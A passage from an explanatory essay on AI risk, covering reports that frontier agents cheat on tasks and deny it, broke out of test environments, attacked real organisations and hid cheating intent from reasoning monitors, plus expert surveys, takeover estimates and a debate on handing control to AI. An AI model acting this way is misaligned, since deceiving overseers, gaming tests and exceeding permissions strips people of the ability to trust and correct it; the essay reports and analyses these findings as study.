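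*OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that Anthropic's agents had also broken into companies from test environments that were supposed to be secure. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute gave cybersecurity tasks to five leading models, and most of them would not admit to cheating when asked. Eight months earlier, Garriga-Alonso had written that models do admit it. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in further tests by the institute, models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations".

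### Whether the differences show developers' effort

Tests that set impossible tasks show how models behave under pressure, but not in everyday work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, comes closer to measuring everyday behavior. It tracks how often agents built on 20 models cheat while completing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

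The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly because these companies tried harder. If good behaviour does depend on effort, the semi-weak default is doubtful, because commercial pressure has not stopped a company from selling a model that cheats in most of its test runs.

The tracker can't establish this by itself, because it measures cheating and not effort. Google's own models differ widely, with 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, so a company's general attitude to safety can't be the whole explanation. Ability also matters, since a stronger model may finish a task honestly where a weaker one would cheat, and a very weak model may be unable to cheat. Newer models have benefited from more research. Some models may behave better because they recognise that they are being tested, and a company may have trained its models against the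 kind of cheating that such tests measure.

The rankings also change with the setting. OpenAI's models lead Gray Swan's table, but in Vaid's experiments all the OpenAI models copied accepted cheats and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5. The different model versions may partly explain this. Self-reports don't predict the order either. Google's models ranked in the middle of the 22-model test, yet one of them is at the bottom of the tracker. Grok does look bad on both, and the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports a cheating rate of 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

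Experiments that change one thing and keep the rest the same give better evidence that effort matters. Tice and colleagues reduced harmful choices from 45% to 9% by adding some documents, and Anthropic's researchers limited the damage from cheating with one line of text. Developers' choices can therefore make a large difference, but nobody outside the companies can say how much of the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% they explain.

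### What good behaviour today shows about stronger systems

The good behaviour of current chatbots is real evidence against many early arguments about AI risk, which pictured a system that would pursue a single goal ruthlessly once it was clever enough. A commenter replying to Hubinger in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is right that intelligent systems have not always behaved this way. Someone who predicted in 2015 that any system able to write good software would also plot against its makers should have changed their mind by now.

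How far this extends to stronger systems depends partly on whether people can still check their work. Training works today largely because people, or programs they trust, can tell a good result from a bad one. Even now this fails when a test is faulty, and agents often exploit the fault. If future systems do work that nobody can check, training may reward whatever looks convincing. This is the first of Hubinger's worries, and chatbots' record on questions that people can check is weak evidence about it.

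Current systems also haven't had a realistic chance to take over, so their failure to try is little evidence of what they would do with one. Garriga-Alonso answers that their written reasoning would reveal such plans, and so far it hasn't. This is a fair point as long as the written reasoning accurately reflects what the model intends. Vaid describes an experiment in which researchers penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under heavy training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down the intention. Developers could avoid this mistake, but only if they know about it and resist the temptation to train on the reasoning.

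Rare failures are a problem even if nothing else changes. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any of 84 runs, but at 95% confidence that result is compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 3.5%. Showing with the same confidence that a system does something disastrous less than once in a million runs would take about three million runs without a disaster, all under conditions like those that matter. A cheating rate of 0.8% is excellent by current standards, but at that rate an agent doing a million tasks a day would cheat on 8,000 of them. For most tasks this would be a nuisance, but it would be more serious if the task were to check the safety of another AI system.

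Garriga-Alonso's plan gives AI systems that task, since each model would help align its successor. If each generation had, say, a 95% chance of passing on good aims intact, the chance that ten generations in a row would do so is about 60%. The plan looks much better if a good model can also detect and repair the faults it inherited, and much worse if models miss faults they share. In the Hugging Face investigation, the model that read the records often adopted the point of view of the agents it was supposed to be examining.

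## What experts and the public expect

Experiments on today's models can't show how AI development as a whole will turn out, so researchers have also asked people who study or build AI what they expect. The largest survey of this kind dates from October 2023, when AI Impacts, a research group, wrote to people who had published the previous year in one of six leading AI conferences and journals and offered them $50 to take part. Of the 18,459 with working email addresses, 2,778 replied, or 15%.

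*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a survey. For the main question, respondents assumed that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to extremely bad, such as human extinction.

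| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Good outcomes are more likely than bad ones | 68% |
| Both extremes have some chance | 64% |
| An extremely bad outcome has at least a 5% chance | 58% |
| An extremely bad outcome has at least a 10% chance | 38% |
| An extremely bad outcome has at least a 25% chance | About 10% |

Survey respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a median chance of 5% and a mean chance of 9%. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely, 48% still gave an extremely bad one at least a 5% chance, and of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave an extremely good one at least 5%. Grace and colleagues infer that there is no strong evidence, understood by all experts, that catastrophe is either certain or implausible. This is probably the survey's most dependable result, because it holds even if all the individual estimates are wrong.

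The estimates depend on how the question is worded. AI Impacts also asked about extinction directly, using different versions of the question for different respondents. The median was 5% when it asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median was 10% when it asked how likely this was to happen because people couldn't control AI, even though that is only one way it could happen and so can't be more likely than the outcome overall. Other studies have found much larger effects. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) describes a 2023 study that asked about human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% among people who answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, among those who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of events such as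 being struck by lightning. The respondents in that study were college graduates, and AI researchers may be less easily swayed.

AI researchers are not expert forecasters. In a 2023 survey, they expected AI to need about 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the best mathematics journals. Three years later, Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) mentioned hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month.

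### Newer surveys and panels

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. Traders on the Manifold prediction market *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* have put a 69% chance on the survey's next median estimate being above 5%.

The most useful newer study is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts read one another's anonymous reasons and could change their answers. Of the 826 trackable invitations, 163 (20%) led to a completed survey. Each expert estimated how much harm particular AI risks would do by 2030, first if organisations and governments continued their existing practices with no new measures against AI risks, and then if they made "pragmatic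 and cost-effective efforts". The table gives the experts' average estimates of the chance of catastrophe from five of the 24 risks.

| Risk | Existing practices only | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities, such as deception or weapons design | 22% | 12% |
| Deliberate use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |
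| Races between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

Catastrophe here means something like a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on a similar scale. That is far short of extinction, and a single hurricane can cost more than $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The risks can't be added together, because one disaster could count under several of them. The study covered only harm, so it can't show whether the same experts expect great benefits.

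Some recent surveys drew on people who were already worried. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes one in which three quarters of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 38% who gave at least 10% in the 2023 survey. Epoch AI characterises the respondents roughly as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. They predicted a year's progress on tests related to AI research quite well, though this is little evidence that they can predict extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of AI Impacts' extinction question to the audience of an event about AI risk at Harvard, and the average answer before the event was about 50%. People who go to such events are unusual, but the question had also been changed to specify that AI advances would be unimpeded.

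The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly asks the same panel of experts about the pace of AI. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average member gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI outdoes any human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer, and a 28% chance of slow progress. A reader who checked the full report replied that this summary misrepresented the answers. Even if the summary is accurate, it is about how fast AI will advance, and people who agree about that can still disagree about whether the result will be good.

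### What the public expects

In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said it was somewhat or very likely. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 63% said the same about AI becoming too advanced for people to control, while 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

On this wording, the public looks far more pessimistic than the researchers. Only about one researcher in ten gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 25% or more, and few people would call even a 25% chance likely. A different wording makes the two groups look alike. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two thirds of respondents in a September poll saw a moderate risk. Someone who puts the chance at 5% might well call that a moderate risk,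 and 58% of the researchers put it at 5% or higher.

Public opinion also follows the news. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, cites a chart from the polling firm Blue Rose Research, dated 9 September 2026 and based on about 2,300 responses. In it, 64% of people thought advanced AI was likely to threaten humanity's survival eventually. A Bloomberg journalist said that attitudes had changed as much in one week as they normally would in a year. Franzen adds that Blue Rose is aligned with the Democrats, and that a technology think tank has accused it of asking leading questions about AI. In 2023, though, 55% of the researchers AI Impacts asked thought that people's concerns about future AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of the research.

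Researchers' views on slowing AI may have changed since 2023, when 35% thought slower progress over the next five years would be best for humanity, 38% wanted faster progress and 27% preferred the current speed. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The 2023 question didn't offer stopping as an option, so the size of the change is uncertain. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites a poll in which 46% of *Live Science* readers wanted AI development halted, but people who choose to answer a website's poll are a poor guide to public opinion.

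### What named researchers predicted in late 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded with his estimate of the danger, and several other researchers gave theirs over the next ten weeks.

Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute, argues in TIME magazine for pausing AI development now (Irving, 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback and had just joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes the opening lecture. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, interviewed Christiano a week later, when Christiano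 spoke as a private citizen.

Three more estimates come from two news reports and an essay. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) covers a talk by a former Google DeepMind scientist. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda, who still works at Google DeepMind. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, repeats a reported figure from Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

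| Researcher | Event | Period | Stated assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | 3 years | Development continues as fast as possible | About 50% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | 1 year | None | About 10% |
| Irving | Everyone dies | None given | None | About 50% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Reports differ | Over 10% |
| Turner | AI kills humanity | 10 years | None | One in three |
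| Nanda | Human extinction | None given | None | At least 10% |
| Williams | Human extinction | 3 years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |

Christiano and Irving both gave a figure of about 50%, but for different outcomes. Christiano's is for a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and people can no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover could also leave people alive and powerless. Irving's figure is for everyone dying, with no deadline. He mentions the next two to ten years only as the period in which people's actions will decide the outcome. He says he is "not claiming precision", and that his figure reflects how many basic questions about AI remain unresolved.

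Christiano's two figures rest on different assumptions. A risk of 10% a year would add up to about 27% over three years, but his three-year figure is much higher, partly because he expects much of the danger to come after the first year and partly because the figure assumes full speed. He hopes governments will step in and lower the real risk.

Accounts of an estimate can easily leave out such an assumption, as Hubinger's case shows. Franzen presents his figure simply as a personal estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction within a decade. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, adds that it applies to future AI "without proper safeguards", and that Hubinger considers the current risk low. If Maxwell is right, Hubinger's overall estimate could be well below 10%, since companies might put proper safeguards in place.

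These researchers are not a representative sample of their field, because people who think the danger is 1% have less reason to publicize their estimate, and newspapers have less reason to report it. Rohin Shah, for example, does not expect catastrophic misalignment by default. He and Nanda do not necessarily disagree, because someone can expect things to go well and still put the chance of extinction at 10%.

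Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to giving such numbers. Most people who hear "10%" from a leading researcher will take it for an expert estimate, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold is right that these figures lack the kind of evidence behind a weather forecast. But vaguer language is open to misreading too, since "a serious risk" could mean 1% to one listener and 50% to another. The numbers at least show that several people who know the technology well do not consider the danger remote.

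### Separating the forecast from the default

It is also hard to learn about the default from these forecasts, because respondents rarely state how much safety effort they are assuming.

A median forecast of a 5% chance of catastrophe can't show that the default is safe, because researchers may already be assuming that people will work to prevent catastrophe. Suppose that two researchers both answer 5%. The first thinks the chance is 5% however hard people try to prevent it. The second thinks it is 41% if people make no special effort and 1% if they make a strong one, and is 90% sure that they will make it. The second researcher's weighted average is also 5% (0.1 × 41% + 0.9 × 1%), so the survey records the same answer from both, even though the second thinks the risk depends heavily on what people do.

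A survey could tell these two apart by asking each of them a pair of questions such as these:

1. Suppose that companies and governments keep up the safety work and regulation they do today but add nothing new. How likely is AI to cause human extinction, or to take control from people permanently, by 2050?
2. Suppose instead that by 2028 every country with a leading AI developer requires independent safety tests and blocks any system that fails them. How likely is the same outcome by 2050?

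The first researcher would answer 5% to both questions, and the second would give a much higher answer to the first question than to the second. Asking respondents how likely each condition is would show how much their ordinary forecasts depend on expecting people to act. A similar pair of questions about extremely good outcomes would show whether respondents expect steering only to prevent disaster or also to make a good future better. Some people count existing safety work as steering, so the survey would also need a version of the first question in which that work stops.

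Saeri and colleagues came close to this design. Their experts thought that pragmatic efforts would roughly halve the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, which suggests they see considerable value in steering. But the researchers deliberately left "pragmatic" efforts vague because they feared that details would influence the answers. One expert may therefore have imagined a voluntary code and another strict licensing. The estimated harm also fell by similar amounts for all 24 risks, between 0.36 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale. The experts may have had good reasons for this, or they may have assumed that a scenario with more safety effort should get a lower number.

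Giving each question to a different random half of the respondents would reduce that temptation, since nobody would see both scenarios. But it would show only the average difference, not which individuals think steering matters. Christiano came close to answering both questions in his interview with Patel. He put the risk of a takeover within a year at about 10%, and said it would be significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down.

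## When letting go of control is reasonable

Someone who expects the default outcome to be bad could still be wrong to want more control over everything. People let go of control all the time, often rightly, by choosing not to direct something or by giving up a power they have. Parents stop choosing their children's friends, and airline passengers sleep while a stranger flies the plane. AI may present this choice on a much larger scale. Some people who work on AI expect or even want a handover, in which people deliberately give AI systems lasting authority over society's direction. Unlike gradual disempowerment, a handover would be a decision, so people can ask in advance when it would be reasonable.

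### Reasons to leave things alone

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known argument against central control in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. An economy depends on countless facts about particular times and places, such as that a ship is about to sail half empty or that a machine is standing idle. Millions of people each know a few of these facts, which change from day to day, and the statistics that reach a planner leave most of them out. Hayek therefore wanted people on the spot to make most decisions, using prices to take account of conditions elsewhere. In his example, when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise without knowing why.

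A superintelligent planner could overcome part of Hayek's argument. With sensors in every port and factory, it could know about the ship and the machine. But some of the relevant facts don't exist until people have to choose. Many workers couldn't say how much extra pay would persuade them to give up their Saturdays until an employer made a real offer. So the argument is weaker against AI than it was against a government ministry in 1945, but it still partly applies.

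Controllers also make mistakes, and everyone has to live with the results. In 1958 the Chinese government told people to kill sparrows because the birds ate grain. Sparrows also ate insects, which multiplied, and in 1960 the government called off the killing. By then it was making a far worse mistake. Local officials, afraid to disappoint their superiors, had exaggerated their harvests enormously. The state took its share of grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. Tyranny made the error much deadlier because villagers who said they were starving risked punishment, and nobody could vote the government out.

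Finally, people have a claim to shape their own lives. If a woman's brother is better with money, he might make her richer by taking over her bank account, but he would still wrong her by doing it without asking. She can decide to let him take over. This reason for restraint applies even to a wise and kind controller, so better AI can't remove it.

All of this supports leaving many decisions to many people, but it doesn't obviously support a handover that could give one AI system more control than any government has ever had. Parekh would prefer billions of AI systems working for eight billion people, which is much closer to what Hayek had in mind. However, billions of copies of the same model might all make the same mistake at once.

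### How mistrust leads to ever more control

Carlsmith's essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* is about the temptation to control too much. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) He borrows the Chinese terms yang, for doing and controlling, and yin, for being receptive and letting go. He thinks deep atheism, a mistrust of both nature and intelligence, can push people towards more and more yang.

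Suppose a town fears floods and builds a dam. It now has to worry about the engineer who operates the dam, so it appoints an inspector. Then it has to worry about the inspector, the council that chooses the inspector, and the neighbouring town that might seize the dam. Each new control is something else that could go wrong, so a person who trusts nothing has no natural stopping point until they control everything.

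Carlsmith wants more room for gentleness, for tolerance of people with different values, and for what he calls "green", the attitude of looking for something to trust or honour in nature. But he devotes much of the last essay to warning against taking these too far. One of his examples is Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers living among grizzly bears in Alaska until one killed and ate him.

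His main reason for not abandoning control is that some things, such as smallpox, cancer cells and invading Nazi soldiers, are simply bad, and anyone who cares about their victims will try to stop them. People rarely have time to understand such a threat fully before deciding whether to fight it, and he thinks fighting can be right anyway. He also defends what he calls humanism, in which people work together to protect what they care about in an indifferent universe. He associates humanism with adulthood, by which he means taking responsibility for what one does and why.

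Carlsmith distinguishes trusting the world from loving, revering or forgiving it. A father can adore his two-year-old without trusting her near a road. So people can respect an animal, a foreign culture or an AI system, and refrain from dominating it, while still taking precautions in case it harms them. The distinction is helpful because it shows that people don't have to either trust something or control it. But it describes an attitude, and people need more definite conditions to decide which powers to give up.

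### Five conditions for giving up control

Each reason for restraint, together with Treadwell's death, suggests a condition for letting go of control. If good decisions depend on knowledge, whoever receives control should have demonstrated competence. If controllers can become tyrants, the new controller needs trustworthy aims, and people should be able to take control back. If controllers make mistakes, somebody must still be able to notice and correct them. And if people have a claim to shape their own lives, those affected should consent. Ordinary cases show that none of these conditions is absolute.

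Demonstrated competence means a record at the same task, under similar conditions, that compares well with the record of whoever does the task now. Excelling at a different task isn't enough, since a chess champion may be a bad driver. Parents let teenagers make decisions they aren't yet good at so that the teenagers will learn, usually when little is at stake, but nobody proposes handing control to an AI for that reason.

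People can sometimes reasonably give control to a person or system without trustworthy aims, if both sides need the same outcome. Passengers don't need to know whether the pilot cares about them, because the pilot also needs the plane to land safely. But this protection lasts only as long as the shared interest does. An AI system that depends on people for electricity and repairs has a reason to keep them alive, and it loses that reason once robots can do the work.

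Giving up control can be reasonable even when it can't be reversed. A patient may agree to have a kidney removed, which no surgeon can undo. This is reasonable because surgeons have performed the operation many thousands of times, so the patient can find out how it usually goes, and if it goes badly, the main victim is someone who agreed to it. An irreversible handover of control to advanced technology would have no such record, and if it went badly, its victims would include people who had opposed it.

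Legislatures allow learner drivers onto the roads without the consent of every pedestrian, but people who dislike the decision can campaign against it and perhaps win next time. A majority that voted for a permanent handover of control would take this possibility away from every later majority. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all his later freedom. Future generations can't consent to remaining under human rule either, but they could later reverse that decision.

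To correct errors, people need not only the legal right to do so but also information that doesn't come only from whoever is in charge, enough understanding to interpret it, and enough skill to take over. An emergency power that nobody has practised using may be of little use. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots had full control of a working aircraft, but they misread the situation and stalled it, and all 228 people on board died.

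The conditions can partly make up for one another. If people can take back control, for example, it may be reasonable to give it to an AI system they only moderately trust. Suppose (the figures are invented) that giving a system control of something brings a gain of 10 if its aims are good, and a loss of 1,000 if its aims are bad and nobody can remove it. Giving it control is then worthwhile only if the chance of good aims is above 1,000 ÷ 1,010, or about 99%. If people would notice the problem and take back control after losing 20, the required chance falls to 20 ÷ 30, or about 67%.

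### How self-driving cars meet the conditions

Supporters of giving AI more authority often point to self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show that AI drives more safely than people, people should drive far less, or not at all (Mills, 2026, *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*). By the same reasoning, once AI is demonstrably better at preventing disasters or curing disease, refusing to hand over control would be irrational or even unethical.

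The evidence on competence is good. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The company has an interest in the result, and choosing comparable human drivers takes some judgement, but the difference is too large to dismiss easily. The record is much less informative about deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would be expected to have about three over Waymo's distance, too few for a reliable comparison.

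Cars also meet the other conditions fairly well. A car doesn't need wise aims, because the passenger chooses the destination and legislators write the traffic rules. Passengers decide whether to get in, and pedestrians, who have no such choice, can vote for people who will restrict the cars. Crashes are hard to hide, and the police, insurers and courts have reasons to investigate them.

Regulators have also shown that they can withdraw permission. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, partly because officials concluded that Cruise had misrepresented how safe its technology was. People in San Francisco could still get around, because human drivers and other companies' cars remained on the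 road. Suspending permits would be harder in a city where hardly anyone had driven for thirty years.

### Which conditions carry over to governing

Governing differs from driving on every condition, as the table shows for an AI system that held general authority over a country.

| Condition | Driving | Governing |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated competence | Millions of similar trips, with human drivers for comparison | Few comparable cases, and some results take decades to appear |
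| Trustworthy aims | The passenger chooses where to go | The ruler has to choose between people's competing aims |
| Reversibility | Regulators can take the cars off the road | The ruler may control the police and courts needed to remove it |
| Consent | Passengers opt in, and voters can change the rules | Nobody can opt out, and later voters may have no say |
| Noticing and correcting errors | Outsiders can see and investigate crashes | People may no longer understand what is happening |

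The demand for demonstrated competence carries over best to government, but only in areas where people agree on what counts as success. An AI system could build a track record in forecasting floods, detecting tax fraud or timing traffic lights, but not in deciding how much freedom to give up for safety, because people who disagree about the answer would also disagree about how well the system had done.

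The last row of the table worries the historian Yuval Noah Harari most. He fears that within 5 to 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). They could still have every legal right to overrule AI, but they wouldn't know when to do it.

Yet societies already delegate some governing decisions to unelected experts. In 1997 the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates, which affect almost every household. The government still chooses the inflation target, the Bank publishes its reasoning, and its governor must write an open letter explaining any miss of more than one percentage point. Parliament can take the power back. An AI system could conceivably do such a job under the same rules, so delegation shouldn't be ruled out just because a decision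 is political. But elected politicians would still choose the aim, and economists outside the Bank would have to remain able to judge how well the system was doing.

### The handover dispute of late 2026

Scott Alexander's October 2026 essay *Against Against Handover* separates two ideas that critics tend to lump together. As Parekh summarises it, successionism holds that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests, and almost everyone in AI safety opposes it. Handoverism, which Alexander finds plausible, holds that people should keep putting their own interests first, but that aligned AI systems in positions of control may serve those interests best.

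Alexander describes five versions of handover, which he calls Kemalist AI (after Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey), President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. These arrangements are very different. Voters can replace a president but not a god, and the members of a parliament can disagree with one another. A night-watchman state, in political philosophy, protects people from violence, theft and fraud and otherwise leaves them alone. Alexander seems to favour the God version, in which people first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

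Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports hearing similar views soon after moving to San Francisco. An employee of a leading AI company told her that permanent rule by a benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and that it was much better than everyone dying. Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would get to consent to it. She also asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, and how people would still be useful to one another. She thinks the promised utopia looks more like a dystopia. She thinks *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community, contains the most concrete account of handover. The proposal also contains a plan for delay.

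Teslo estimates that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside AI companies holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles at those companies. The estimate is based on impressions from a few weeks of conversations, and it includes both people who welcome a handover and people who are resigned to one. The second group's view is closer to technological determinism than to a belief that AI would rule well.

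*The Silent Consensus* (2026), which Dean Ball adapted from a lecture he gave at Harvard in October, mainly argues against resignation to AI displacing humans. Ball is OpenAI's head of strategic futures, but he presents these views as his own and not necessarily the company's. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that the industry agrees on human displacement only because "people share the intuition that it is inevitable." He argues that people who held this view five or ten years ago would have expected today's AI to cause far more unemployment than it has. This is a fair point about timing, but it doesn't show what will happen when AI can do nearly all work. Ball admits that he may be wrong, and he thinks people may have to give up many of the basic principles of liberalism if autonomous AI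 companies begin to outcompete human ones.

The dispute reached a wider public on 25 November, when Mills reported in Axios that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. She cited sources familiar with internal discussions and an old company slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box". She also reported that rivals objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

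Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In a 2024 essay, he suggested that AI systems might one day distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. But he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

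Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro, he compared AI government to autocracy, which would not be justified even if it made decisions more efficiently. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", the same words Altman had used at a conference earlier that month. Axios stood by its story.

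Not everybody believed Amodei's denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address his earlier remarks. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Company co-founder Tom Brown, for example, is on Parekh's list of people who expect a "handoff". But Mowshowitz, a long-time commentator on AI, says in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) that the denial matches everything he knows of Amodei's public statements. The closest he could find to contrary evidence was the slide, which he dates to 2023 and doubts had full corporate approval.

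On the published evidence, Mowshowitz has the better case about Amodei himself. The remark about life-critical decisions can easily refer to tasks such as driving, and the passage about distributing resources describes a possibility without recommending it. Brown's expectations are evidence of Brown's views, not Amodei's. The report also concerned "some decision-making power", which is far less than free will. As Mowshowitz points out, he gives AI some decision-making power whenever he lets a Claude agent write software for him.

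A different objection applies even if Amodei is sincere. Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that nobody voted to build machines that could replace people, and that voters would refuse if asked. In Lovely's view, the companies are making a decision as large as a handover without the consent that Amodei says such a decision needs.

### The line between governing and doing a task

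Amodei's defence depends on distinguishing between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a particular task from start to finish. His examples of such tasks are driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He thinks giving AI more freedom in such work is clearly desirable in many cases and would save many lives. He also thinks it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, to limit job losses or to keep AI from building more powerful systems by itself.

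The distinction between doing a task and governing is sound for clear cases, but many jobs involve both. Allocating hospital beds is partly a task, but it also requires deciding whether a young patient should come before an old one, or a very sick patient before a slightly sick one who arrived first. People would normally want a public body to settle such questions. An AI system that applied that body's rules would be doing a task, while one that made up its own rules would be governing, even if both did exactly the same work on most days.

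Letting AI write software can also be unreasonable when the software is another AI system. The next model's aims may affect far more people than most laws do, and The Straits Times reports that Claude was already writing over 90% of Anthropic's code in September. Amodei singles out AI that develops its own successors too autonomously as something that may need limits.

Whether it is reasonable to let go of control depends less on the type of work than on who sets the aims and who can overrule the result in practice. The Bank of England passes this test because the government chooses its target and can change the arrangement. An AI adviser to a minister could fail if officials could no longer check its recommendations and the minister therefore approved them all. Many small delegations, each sensible alone, could also fail together if they left nobody able to overrule anything important. Amodei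 accuses his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". To pass this test, both they and Anthropic would have to show that people can still stop and correct what their systems do.

### Lives lost by refusing

The best argument for giving AI systems more control is that worse decisions kill people. If an AI system would run hospitals, food supplies and disaster relief much better than people do, insisting on human control means some people die so that others can stay in charge. Those who die may not have agreed to this. An adult can reasonably risk his own life by climbing a mountain, but a voter who prefers a bad health ministry run by humans to a good one run by AI also risks other people's lives.

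The argument is strong against refusing to use AI at all, but weaker as a case for permanently handing over control, because people can have many of the benefits without doing so. Suppose (again with invented figures) that an AI system with final authority over a country's hospitals would save 20,000 lives a year. The same system would save 17,000 if doctors could overrule it, since they would sometimes do so wrongly. Keeping the veto would therefore mean 3,000 more deaths a year, which is terrible, but many fewer than the 20,000 additional deaths from not using the system at all.

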